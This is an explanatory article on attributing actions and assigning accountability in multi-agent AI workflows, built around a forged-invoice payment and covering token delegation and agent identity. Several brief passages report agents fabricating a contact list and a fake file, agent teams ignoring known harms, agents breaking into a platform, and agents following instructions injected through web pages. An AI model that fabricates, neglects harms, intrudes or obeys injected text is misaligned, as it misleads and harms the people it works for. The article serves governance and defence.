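# Who did what in multi-agent AI workflows: attributing actions and responsibility

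## The four questions in "who did it?"

In a multi-agent AI workflow, several AI agents and ordinary programs share a task, each doing one part and passing on the result. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through other software, reads the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write code, research questions, process documents and answer customers. When a workflow goes wrong, people ask who did it. Attribution means establishing which actor performed, authorised or caused an action. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. People easily confuse the two because, in a simple case such as one clerk making a bad payment, both lead to the same person.

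### How a workflow runs

A multi-agent workflow starts with a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents act. The principal sends a request to an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task and hands the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. Each sub-agent makes tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a database query or a payment, then reports back and stops. The delegation chain is the sequence of hand-overs from the principal through the agents to the tool that finally acts.

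Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from June 2025, describes one such system. A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan and starts three to five sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent searches on its own, using several tools in parallel, and sends back a condensed result. The lead agent then decides whether it has enough or should start more sub-agents. Nobody fixes these steps beforehand, and early versions started fifty sub-agents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction about the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

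An agent run is one execution of an agent, from start to stop, and the same model can have many runs at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats each running copy as a separate agent with its own context, even when all the copies come from one specification. In mid-2026, most of the companies consulted for the report had plenty of agents but rarely connected them by design, except in coding tools, where an orchestrator routinely starts workers. The example below is therefore a little ahead of common practice.

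### An invoice for 48,000 euros

Suppose an employee in a company's accounts department asks an orchestrator to clear the overdue invoices, and the orchestrator starts three sub-agents. A reader agent opens the invoices and copies the amounts and bank details. One forged invoice names a real supplier but gives a new account number that belongs to a stranger, and the reader agent copies that number. A checker agent confirms that the number has a valid format and that the name is on the supplier list, but its task doesn't include checking who owns the account. A payer agent then sends 48,000 euros to the account. The company requires a person's approval only for payments of 50,000 euros or more, so the payment goes through without it.

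A week later the real supplier writes to ask where its money is, and the company calls its bank. The bank's log has one entry for the payment, under a service account (an account for software rather than a person) that all the company's agents share. Nobody at the company chose to pay a stranger. The forger arranged it but is out of reach, and the company still has to work out what happened on its own side.

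The Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five allied agencies warn of a case of this kind in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Several agents jointly approve a payment, and the outcome is wrong. Because each agent worked within a narrow scope, it is hard to tell which component or design choice produced the error.

### Four answers

The question of execution, the narrowest of the four, is which agent run carried out the action. The answer is one particular run of the payer agent, but the company can't identify it from the bank's log. If five payer runs were working through invoices that afternoon, all five used the same account.

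On whose authority did that run act? It acted for the employee, who asked the orchestrator to pay what was overdue, and it stayed within a limit that the company had set. But the employee asked it to pay debts, and a forged invoice isn't a debt, so the payer run had permission to send the money but no real mandate to send it there. The shared account also makes this question harder to answer. A credential is a secret or token that software uses to prove who it is and what it may do, and Reid and colleagues list shared credentials among the ways an organisation loses the link from an agent to its principal. ASD's ACSC describe a worse case, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement workflow and uses an agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate throughout because its entries carry a trusted agent's identity.

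Cause is harder to establish. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) gives the standard test, which counts an act as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Nearly everything in the invoice case passes. The money would have stayed where it was if the reader agent had flagged the changed number, if the checker agent had looked up the owner, if the approval limit had been lower, or if the forger had not acted. The test therefore identifies contributors, but singling out one of them as *the* cause requires a judgement about what each should have done. On that judgement, the payer run is a poor candidate and the missing ownership check is a good one. However, the checker run did everything its instructions required, so the next question is who wrote them. It may have been a person, or it may have been another agent run, if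 the orchestrator composed them on the spot as Anthropic's lead agent does.

Reid and colleagues separate three difficulties in finding the decisive step: the record may have holes, the record may be complete but the step still hard to pick out, or the harm may have come from many individually reasonable actions, so that no decisive step exists. They also retell a real case in which one agent carried out an action that another had caused. In the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a chat and files, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. When o3 told Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that came across the file then took it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Although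 Sonnet made the file, the invention was o3's, and it spread from agent to agent through the shared file system without a message.

Accountability must rest with a person or an organisation. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition: an accountable actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which can pass judgement and may impose sanctions. An agent run can explain itself while it is still active, but nobody can fine it. The accountable actor need not have caused the harm. It may simply hold the relevant post or have the money. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites company law as a precedent, since it assigns liability to the firm as a single body rather than to individual employees. The company is therefore accountable to the supplier. Within the company,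 the accountable person is whoever runs the payment process, if the company has named someone to that role.

Which answer matters depends on who is asking. The security team needs to know which run acted, so that it can stop that run and revoke its access. An auditor needs to know who authorized the action. An engineer needs to know what caused it, because stopping the payer run doesn't change the checker's instructions. The supplier needs to know who will pay it 48,000 euros.

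*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem differently, into three questions for an auditor: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Compliance is worth asking about, but in the invoice case the system complied with every rule the company had written. The format was valid, the name was known, and the amount was under the limit. "Who or what" also groups software components with people, though only a person can owe anyone an explanation. The paper is most useful on the gap between an action's execution and what led to it. In one of its examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which calls an outside service through a third-party add-on. The log contains B's call but not A's request, so an auditor can see the executor but not the chain that led to the call.

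### Many hands

This difficulty predates multi-agent AI workflows. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, holding the people at the top responsible for everything or spreading responsibility over the whole group, because he argued that both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to keep judging individuals by what they caused and whether they could have acted otherwise.

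That requires examining excuses, which Thompson returned to in 2017. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in organisations, where people are replaceable. But if it excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Agent runs are far more replaceable than clerks, so this excuse will come up often. For example, another run would have sent the money if that payer run hadn't. Ignorance is little better as an excuse, because a manager who didn't foresee a particular mistake is still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Whoever designed the payment process would struggle to plead ignorance of forged invoices, which are a form of business email compromise, where criminals trick companies into sending them money. According to IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, these frauds accounted for $3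 billion of losses in 2025, more than any other internet crime except investment fraud.

Thompson still thinks some responsibility is left over after each individual has taken their share of the blame, because the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. This is close to what writers on AI call a responsibility gap. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that such "in principle" conclusions are too quick and arise mainly from a poor choice of method. The invoice case fits their view better, because one missing check accounts for most of the loss, whereas Thompson had oil spills and financial crises in mind.

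Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, describe the four levels at which she found it: companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions, separate groups write separate modules and borrow others, systems depend on other systems, and hardware can also be at fault. As a result, the most visible causes of a mishap often "do not converge with its locus of decision making", which describes the payer run rather well. Machine learning has since added another layer, because developers build on models that other companies trained, and each of those models is the work of many hands.

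Nissenbaum also warned against blaming the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Once people have one explanation for an error, they tend to underestimate the part humans played. "The payer agent did it" is a true statement about execution, but accepting it as an answer about accountability leaves nobody accountable.

### What agents add

The "many hands" Nissenbaum describes are mostly people, and most of them finish their work before the system runs. Agents add more hands during the task, and these exist only briefly. A company can ask a clerk a week later why she accepted a new account number, but the reader run ended within minutes, and only the records somebody kept remain. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability don't deter actors this short-lived.

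Because an agent can run as many copies, "the payer agent" names a design but doesn't identify which run acted. This problem was much larger in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Copies also share flaws. If one reader run accepts a forged account number, the others probably will too, whereas a team of human clerks might include someone suspicious enough to question it. The company should therefore check its other payments.

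Agents also choose their steps at run time. Anthropic found that its agents behaved differently from one run to the next even with identical prompts, and ASD's ACSC attributes such variation to randomness in the model, differences in context and changing inputs. Putting the same invoices through again may therefore not reproduce the mistake, and a clean second run proves little. Anthropic's engineers ran into this problem when users complained that agents were missing obvious information, and they couldn't see why until they added full tracing.

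Agents can also be chosen at run time. Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in June 2026, points out that when a coordinating agent picks specialist agents from other companies, no human chose that combination, and the business that deployed the coordinator may not know which agents acted for it. Users can do less about this as the chain gets longer, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) doubts that a user could reasonably be expected to audit a sub-agent many hand-overs away.

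A failure can spread through a whole system before a person has time to step in, so human control depends on the few points where the workflow has to stop and wait. The invoice workflow had one such point, at 50,000 euros, and the payment was for 48,000 euros, so it went through without stopping.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that multi-agent systems have no mechanism for attribution. It contrasts them with human organisations, where the chain of command eases the many-hands problem by settling who bears ultimate responsibility. Among agents, it argues, the orchestrator has authority in name but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while each sub-agent controls its own step but cannot see the rest. This description fits the invoice case, where the payer run could send the money but never saw the invoice. However, the paper's conclusion goes too far.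 Thompson doubted that the chain of command solves the problem even among humans, and Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation that governs every agent can trace both causes and principals, provided it sets up the identities and records to do so. The company in the example governed every agent but had given them all the same account, so it lacked the separate identities needed to trace their actions.

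## Naming who answers for a workflow before it runs

A company can settle accountability before the first invoice arrives by deciding who must explain a wrong payment and put it right. The other three questions, execution, authority and cause, depend on what happens during the run. If the company doesn't assign accountability in advance, the people involved will argue about it after the loss, when each has a reason to blame someone else.

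### Who controls what

The company should list everyone who shapes what the workflow does, write down what each of them controls and knows, and then name one owner for each kind of bad outcome. Control and knowledge matter because nobody can fairly answer for something they could neither influence nor foresee.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first published in January, gives a good starting list of responsible parties. Outside the company that deploys the agents, it lists model developers, agent system providers and tool providers. Inside the company, senior managers set goals and limits, product teams design and test the agents, security teams set the baseline protections, and users follow the rules and report problems. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic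 AI* (2026) summarises a May update that separates companies that provide agent platforms from companies that build applications on them.

The invoice company builds its own agents on another company's model. Its list might look like this:

| Party | Controls | Knows or could find out | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves in general | The model's known weaknesses, but nothing about these invoices | Whatever its contract promises |
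| Bank, as tool provider | What the payment tool accepts and logs | Which account received the money | Carrying out orders as given and keeping the log |
| Finance director | The 50,000-euro limit | How large most invoices are, and how common fraud is | Letting smaller payments through unseen |
| Head of accounts payable | Which checks a payment must pass | How suppliers normally change their bank details | Money going to the wrong party |
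| Product team | The agents' instructions and tools | What the checker agent really tests | Checks that don't work as specified |
| Security team | The agents' credentials | Which runs share an account | Being unable to tell the runs apart |
| Employee | The request | Which invoices are overdue | Making a proper request and reporting anything odd |
| Approver | A yes or no above the limit | What the approval request shows | The payments they approve |

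The 50,000-euro limit records a person's decision that nobody will check smaller payments, so the finance director answers for it and should know how much money passes below the limit. The January framework describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent needs approval only for critical steps such as a payment above a set amount. But it also lists making payments, with no minimum, among the irreversible actions that may need approval, and it suggests a further check on unusual behaviour. A first payment to a new account is risky at 4,000 euros as well as at 48,000, so a limit on size alone was a poor choice for this workflow.

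Writing the list also exposes tasks that nobody was assigned. In the original workflow, nobody had the job of checking who owned the account. Once the head of accounts payable answers for money going to the wrong party, that person has a reason to ask which agent makes the check, and would learn that none does. If the orchestrator writes the checker's instructions during the run, the product team still answers for allowing that.

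IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, updated in May, includes a worked case from the accountancy firm PwC in Singapore, which uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for the application and for making sure people oversee it. A risk team advises on controls, the team that built the system also watches for changes in the underlying model, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. PwC has an easier problem than the invoice company because it can correct a bad draft, whereas a bank transfer often can't be reversed.

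Duties are harder to assign to outside parties because the company can bind them only by contract. IMDA recommends terms on security, performance and data protection. If the terms leave gaps, the company should reconsider whether the deployment is acceptable. How many duties a company can assign also depends on who governs the agents, and Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers on that basis. In the lowest tier, one organisation governs every agent and can change whatever it likes. In the middle tier, several organisations work under agreed rules, so none of them can fix the whole system alone. In open environments there is no central authority, and some risks may have no existing actor responsible for them. The invoice company is in the lowest tier, so it should leave no row blank. If suppliers' own agents began submitting invoices and negotiating payment dates, the company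 would need those suppliers' agreement to fill in the table.

### Liability firebreaks

When agents from different companies hand work to each other, contracts can pass liability along the chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes the ordinary case, in which agent A hands a task to B, and B hands part of it to C. If C's work causes a loss, A claims from B under their agreement, and B then claims from C. B remains liable to A even when C is at fault, and must also show A that it checked C's work.

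The paper doubts that this is enough in long chains and proposes liability firebreaks, which are points that a contract fixes beforehand. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, which in effect insures the user against failures by sub-agents, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. The paper calls for stricter firebreaks where an action is irreversible, such as executing a financial trade. It assigns the liability to the agent itself, but the agent owns nothing and can't pay anyone, so in practice a company behind the agent would have to accept it.

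In the invoice case all the agents belong to the company that already owes the supplier, so accepting liability would change nothing. But if the company had put a firebreak wherever the bank details on an invoice differ from those on file, the payer agent would have stopped and asked the head of accounts payable whether the request to clear overdue invoices also covered sending money to a new account. Accepting liability would matter too if the company had rented its payer agent from a payments firm. The firm would then have to cover the 48,000 euros or refuse to pay without new authority, and it would presumably charge more for taking the risk.

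The company needs both a firebreak, which determines where a loss stops, and IMDA's roles, which determine who has work to do. Without a named owner, a halted agent has no suitable person to ask, and its request will probably go to whoever started the task. Without a firebreak, the owner learns of the payment a week later, when the supplier complains. The tiers that Reid and colleagues describe come before either, because a company can impose a stop on its own agents but has to negotiate one with everybody else.

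### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines cause harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He started from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they have control over it, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that.

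A machine that learns while it operates breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses a meeting and the company loses money. The lift has changed its own settings in response to the building's traffic, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this wait. Better engineering can't remove such errors, because the system learns by trial and error and must make some mistakes to improve. The operator has no more control than the manufacturer. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

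Language-model agents usually don't change their underlying model as they work, so they aren't quite the machines Matthias had in mind. But they choose their own steps, and nobody at the invoice company could have predicted that a particular reader run would copy a forged number without comment. The gap is real if responsibility requires predicting the particular act, but I think that requirement is too strict.

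Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning buyers of the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is the main one for the invoice company. By Thompson's standard for managers, the finance director need only have foreseen that agents copying bank details would sometimes copy false ones, not this particular forgery.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener (2024) argues that AI leaves too many responsible people rather than too few. He holds that people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. His model case, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still can't tell the parents that the death has nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what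 happened and an assurance that he took care.

Kiener then considers a self-driving car that crashes because its software speeds up in a brief gap in the fog and its owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. The engineer and the owner must both answer for it, because one person's contribution does not excuse another's. A small contribution may weaken the duty to answer but does not remove it.

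Most philosophers don't accept this as a form of moral responsibility, as Kiener acknowledges, and it amounts to less than blame or compensation. But it fits the invoice case, where the finance director, the head of accounts payable and the product team all contributed to the loss and all had a duty to guard against it. The supplier wants one person who can speak for the company and get the money paid, not explanations from three people. Naming an owner in advance makes this abundance of responsible people manageable and creates the duty that Kiener's account requires.

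Other replies treat the responsibility gap as less serious. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems needn't create one, and that a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) attribute to Königs the similar view that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Goetze proposes that people take responsibility for machines they are closely tied to, much as one person can answer for another. Tigard focuses on the forward-looking duty to put things right.

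Tibebu and Shemtaga agree with the pessimists and offer a proof. They set four conditions for a fair system that assigns responsibility to individual parties: each must have contributed to the outcome, none may bear more than they could foresee, at least one must bear a real share, and the shares must cover the whole outcome. Within their model, no system can meet all four once the agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence each other in a loop. More oversight or auditing doesn't help unless the agents also become less autonomous. Their example is a hospital system that reallocates ventilators based on its own forecasts and overrides the doctors' protocol.

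The proof is a weaker objection than it sounds to assigning responsibility in advance. A company that promises to pay for whatever its agents do voluntarily gives up one of the four conditions, because it accepts responsibility for more than it could foresee, as insurers do. The invoice payment also went from the employee's request to the bank without looping back to a person before the money left.

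Still, naming an owner doesn't make that owner guilty of what goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, which Tibebu and Shemtaga list as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Naming an owner helps most with the last three, because it settles who must explain, to whom, and who must prevent the next case. It would not close Danaher's "retribution gap", where people want to punish someone but no one deserves it. In the invoice case, the forger deserves the punishment, so this gap is small.

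### Blame without control

A named owner can also be a scapegoat. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with little control over what an automated system does can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against adding human experts to a delegation chain merely to take the liability.

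Before the invoice company puts a name in the last column of the table, it should make sure that the person can do something about what they answer for. The employee is the obvious candidate because they are junior and made the request under their own name, but they couldn't see the forged invoice, change the checker's instructions or stop the payer run. The head of accounts payable would be in much the same position if the company gave them the title without the power to add a check or halt payments.

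Approvers are at particular risk. Suppose the limit had been 40,000 euros and the agents had sent a manager this request: "Pay 48,000 euros to a known supplier. Account format valid." The manager clicks "approve". The log now shows a human decision, but the manager decided only about the supplier and the amount, because the request didn't mention the new account number. An approval is evidence only about what the approver could see, had the time and knowledge to judge, and was free to refuse. The record should therefore keep the request as it appeared on the screen, along with the click.

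To spot approvals that have become a formality, IMDA suggests measuring how often people reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take to respond. A very low rate of rejections and changes may mean that people approve everything without checking, and very quick answers may come from people who are tired or trust the system too much. Neither measurement is proof, since a manager who approves 400 payments in a row may be careless, or the agents may have made 400 correct payments. A company could tell the difference by occasionally inserting a request that ought to fail, such as one with a changed account number, and seeing whether anyone stops it.

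*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that overseers who receive too many approval requests start approving by habit, and recommends demanding more effort from them only where the stakes or the uncertainty are high. IMDA similarly advises keeping requests short, making the risk clear, and requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. In one of IMDA's cases, the technology company Tencent lets its coding agent read files without permission but requires approval before it edits them, and that approval expires when the session ends. For the invoice company, asking the approver one question about a changed account number would produce better evidence than collecting fifty clicks on routine payments.

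### Bystanders

Even with good information, people are less likely to act when others could act instead. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. The students then heard one of the other speakers, actually a recording, who seemed to be having a seizure. Among students who believed that only they could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62 percent among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31 percent among those who believed four others were. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each listener feels less obliged to act because the duty seems to be shared.

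Repeating the bystander experiment with language-model agents isn't enough to show whether they behave this way, because the models have probably read about it. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) runs the same design with simulated people in groups of two, three and six, but a match with the human result could be recall. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), some classic psychological effects appeared in the agents only when the prompt named the experiment, which is a reason to suspect recall. That paper's bystander test is still to come. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses the name for a different problem, the tendency of models to reason less independently under pressure from their peers.

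Better evidence comes from agents doing ordinary work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Siddarth Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under 1,000 dollars a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

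Teams usually chose worse than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The second task involved a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. On that task, teams did worse by 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 with the other models. A company therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from a team's results on another task.

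To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed the harm, or tried to fix it. In the Mythos Preview sepsis runs, teams did all three less often than single agents. They stayed within their assigned modules, and some agents that saw the problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16 percent on the recommender, which wasn't statistically significant. Because the behaviours were observed rather than assigned at random, even the 84 percent figure doesn't establish cause. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis teams but at best a partial one for the others.

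The attempted remedies are more useful to anyone designing a workflow, because here the experimenters controlled what changed. On the sepsis task, neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor having agents review each other's work closed the gap. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements brought the gain to 32 points, which put the teams slightly above the single agents. On the recommender task, the lead alone added less than 2 points. The lead and the written requirements together added about 8, short of the 12 needed to match a single agent.

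All five models came from one developer, so other companies' agents may respond differently. The invoice company could still easily copy the experiment by making one agent responsible for the whole payment rather than a single step, stating in writing that money must never go to an unverified account, and letting that agent stop the payer run. It should then test the team with forged invoices before giving it access to the bank. When the agent stops a payment, it should send the question to the head of accounts payable, who will have to answer to the supplier if the money goes to the wrong account.

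## Giving each agent run a traceable identity

A named owner can explain a wrong payment only if someone can tell which agent run made it. In the invoice case, the shared service account prevents this. The company needs to give each run its own identity, meaning a name that other software can check, and tie it to the person the run is working for. Existing standards mostly cover this within a single company, but it is still partly a research problem when a task passes through several companies.

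### What an identity can belong to

"The payer agent" could mean the language model, the model together with its instructions and tools, or one run of that combination on one afternoon. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 sources, add the workload, which is the process or container (a sealed-off environment for a program) that a particular computer is executing. At the invoice company the levels look like this:

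| Level | In the invoice case | When it changes | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model behind all three sub-agents | When the company switches to another model or version | The reader and the payer |
| Configured agent | The payer's instructions and tools | When the product team edits them | Five payer runs |
| Workload | The process that executes a payer run | When the process restarts | Two runs inside one process |
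| Run | One execution of the payer | Every time | The separate steps within the run |

A model is a set of files, so its developer can compute a hash of them, a short code that changes whenever the files change. The hash identifies the model that was running, but it is the same for every copy. If the company's log recorded only the model's name, an investigator couldn't tell whether the payment came from an agent that was supposed to make payments. The model and the configuration are still worth recording, because an engineer who finds a flaw in either will want to find the other runs that shared it.

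Each run is its own workload if the company starts a new container for every run. But if one long-lived process handles fifty invoices in fifty runs, the infrastructure identifies them all as a single workload, so the agent software has to add a run number itself.

Existing internet standards are vague on this point. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains OAuth, the system that lets an application read someone's calendar without their password. Each application has a client identifier. At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, two of its groups discussed whether that identifier names a piece of software or one instance of it, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* by the identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026). The difference matters much more for an agent that starts sub-agents than for a calendar application.

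### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

When agents share a service account, the log shows only that one of the company's agents made the payment, which is true but nearly useless. A borrowed login is worse because it makes the entry false. If the employee had signed in to the bank's website and let the payer agent use the session, the log would record the payment as the employee's, and an auditor would have no reason to look further.

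*Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's access to a customer database. The agent follows instructions hidden in a web page and exports the customer list at two in the morning. To the security team, this looks like a legitimate export by the employee, because nothing in the record shows that a machine did it.

Borrowed logins also weaken the evidence of what people did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute, warns that agents running under a user's account undermine "non-repudiation", the security term for having records good enough that people can't plausibly deny their actions. When an employee and an agent share a login, the employee may be unable to prove that the agent made a payment, but can also blame the agent for one they made themselves. The post describes the same problem with agents that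 people run on their own computers, where the agent usually inherits all its user's permissions.

Both habits are common. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software vendor, in which only 21.9 percent of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared API keys (fixed codes that let one program use another). Gravitee sells tools to manage this kind of access, so it has an interest in finding a problem, but the result is plausible because sharing a key is the quickest way to get an agent working.

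### Impersonation and delegation

An OAuth token is a digital document that a program presents with each request to show what it may do. The company's authorization server issues and signs it. If the token names only the employee, the agent is impersonating them. Under delegation, the token names the employee and the agent separately, so the receiving service can see that the agent is acting for the employee. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends replacing impersonation with delegation.

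RFC 8693, an IETF standard from January 2020, describes how a program exchanges one token for another. In delegation, the agent sends the authorization server the user's token and its own credential. The server checks both, decides whether this agent may act for this user, and returns a new token with the user in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent in the "act" (actor) field. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token has no actor field, so a company that uses token exchange doesn't necessarily use delegation.

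Impersonation persists partly because it needs no special support from the receiving service. Delegation helps an investigator only if that service reads and stores the actor field. A bank that logs only the subject will have the same record either way, so the invoice company should ask its bank which fields it logs before redesigning its tokens.

Some runs have no user. If the company cleared its invoices automatically every night, there would be no employee to name. The agent would act under its own identity, and the company would have to look up the agent's owner. As South points out, an agent can also alternate between acting for a user and acting on its own. It can also take requests from a team whose members have different permissions, and South found no widely used protocol for agents shared in this way. For a payment, the company can avoid this problem by requiring one person to make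 the request.

### The payment token, hop by hop

When the employee asks the orchestrator to clear the overdue invoices, the orchestrator exchanges the employee's token and its own credential for a new token. Simplified, the new one contains:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee-317",
  "act": { "sub": "orchestrator/run-41" }
}
```

The orchestrator then hands the payment to a payer run, which makes the same exchange with this token and its own credential. The server puts the payer run in the actor field and moves the orchestrator one level down:

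```json
{
  "iss": "invoice-company-login",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "sub": "employee-317",
  "scope": "pay-invoice",
  "exp": "14:35",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payer/run-207",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator/run-41" }
  }
}
```

The first two fields give the issuer and the audience, the only service that should accept the token. The scope is what the token permits, and "exp" is when it expires. The outermost actor, payer run 207, made the payment. The next actor in, orchestrator run 41, gave it the job, and both were working for employee 317. If the payer run had gone through a separate payment program, that program would be the outermost actor and the others would each move one level in. Because the server signs the whole token, a run can't alter the names without invalidating the signature.

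With this token in its log, the bank could tell the company which of the five payer runs sent the money. However, the nested names of earlier actors are only informational, because RFC 8693 requires the receiving service to base its decision on the subject and the current actor. Darinor calls the result "a delegation chain nobody enforces yet". If the security team learned that orchestrator run 41 was compromised, the company's server would have to stop issuing tokens that descend from it, because the bank wouldn't reject a token for having that run in its history.

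The token also omits the reader and checker runs, because they gave the payer run information rather than authority. An investigator with only the token would find the right payer run but not how the false number reached it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where content came from, and argues that a system should consult both each time an agent calls a tool.

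A more precise scope could have prevented the loss. "Pay-invoice" permits any invoice payment, but an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the token specify a payee, an account and an amount. NIST mentions this extension as a remedy for such broad permissions. The server would have to take the account number from the company's supplier records, because if it used the reader run's output, the token would authorise the transfer to the forger.

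The company could also use the precise token to help pause the agent when an account number has changed. A protocol called CIBA lets an agent ask the identity system for permission while the user is away from the screen. The system sends a prompt to the user's registered device and issues a token only after the user approves. The company could send that prompt to the head of accounts payable.

A valid token doesn't guarantee that the agent holding it will behave. Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent that reads an attacker's instructions halfway through a task and begins following them. Its token is still valid and its model is unchanged, so every identity check passes. An investigator could identify the right run from the log, but would need the run's transcript to find out why the agent acted as it did.

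### Credentials that expire

The exchange depends on the payer run having its own credential. A fixed API key is a poor choice because, as NIST points out, anyone who obtains the key can use it, and keys often end up in configuration files and logs. A credential that expires after ten minutes limits how long a thief can use it.

SPIFFE, a set of open standards for identifying running software, lets a company issue such credentials without first giving each program a secret. The company registers the traits of a genuine payer process, such as its program image and system account. When a process asks for a credential, SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, inspects the process from outside. If the process matches, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate that carries a name. Two processes with such certificates can verify each other when they connect. Otsuka and colleagues rate this the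 most mature part of agent identity, and report that Block, a payments company, uses it in production together with OAuth.

With SPIFFE, the company still has to choose the name on the certificate, and if that name ends at "payer", all five payer runs share it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE identifies infrastructure and can't show which model is running inside a container. This gap is small for the invoice company, because its own records should show which model it installed.

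A verified connection identifies only the two programs at its ends. If the payer run reaches the bank through a gateway, the connection gives the bank only the gateway's identity. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, is developing tokens that travel with the request. The sender signs each request with a private key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. The signature covers details such as the address and the time.

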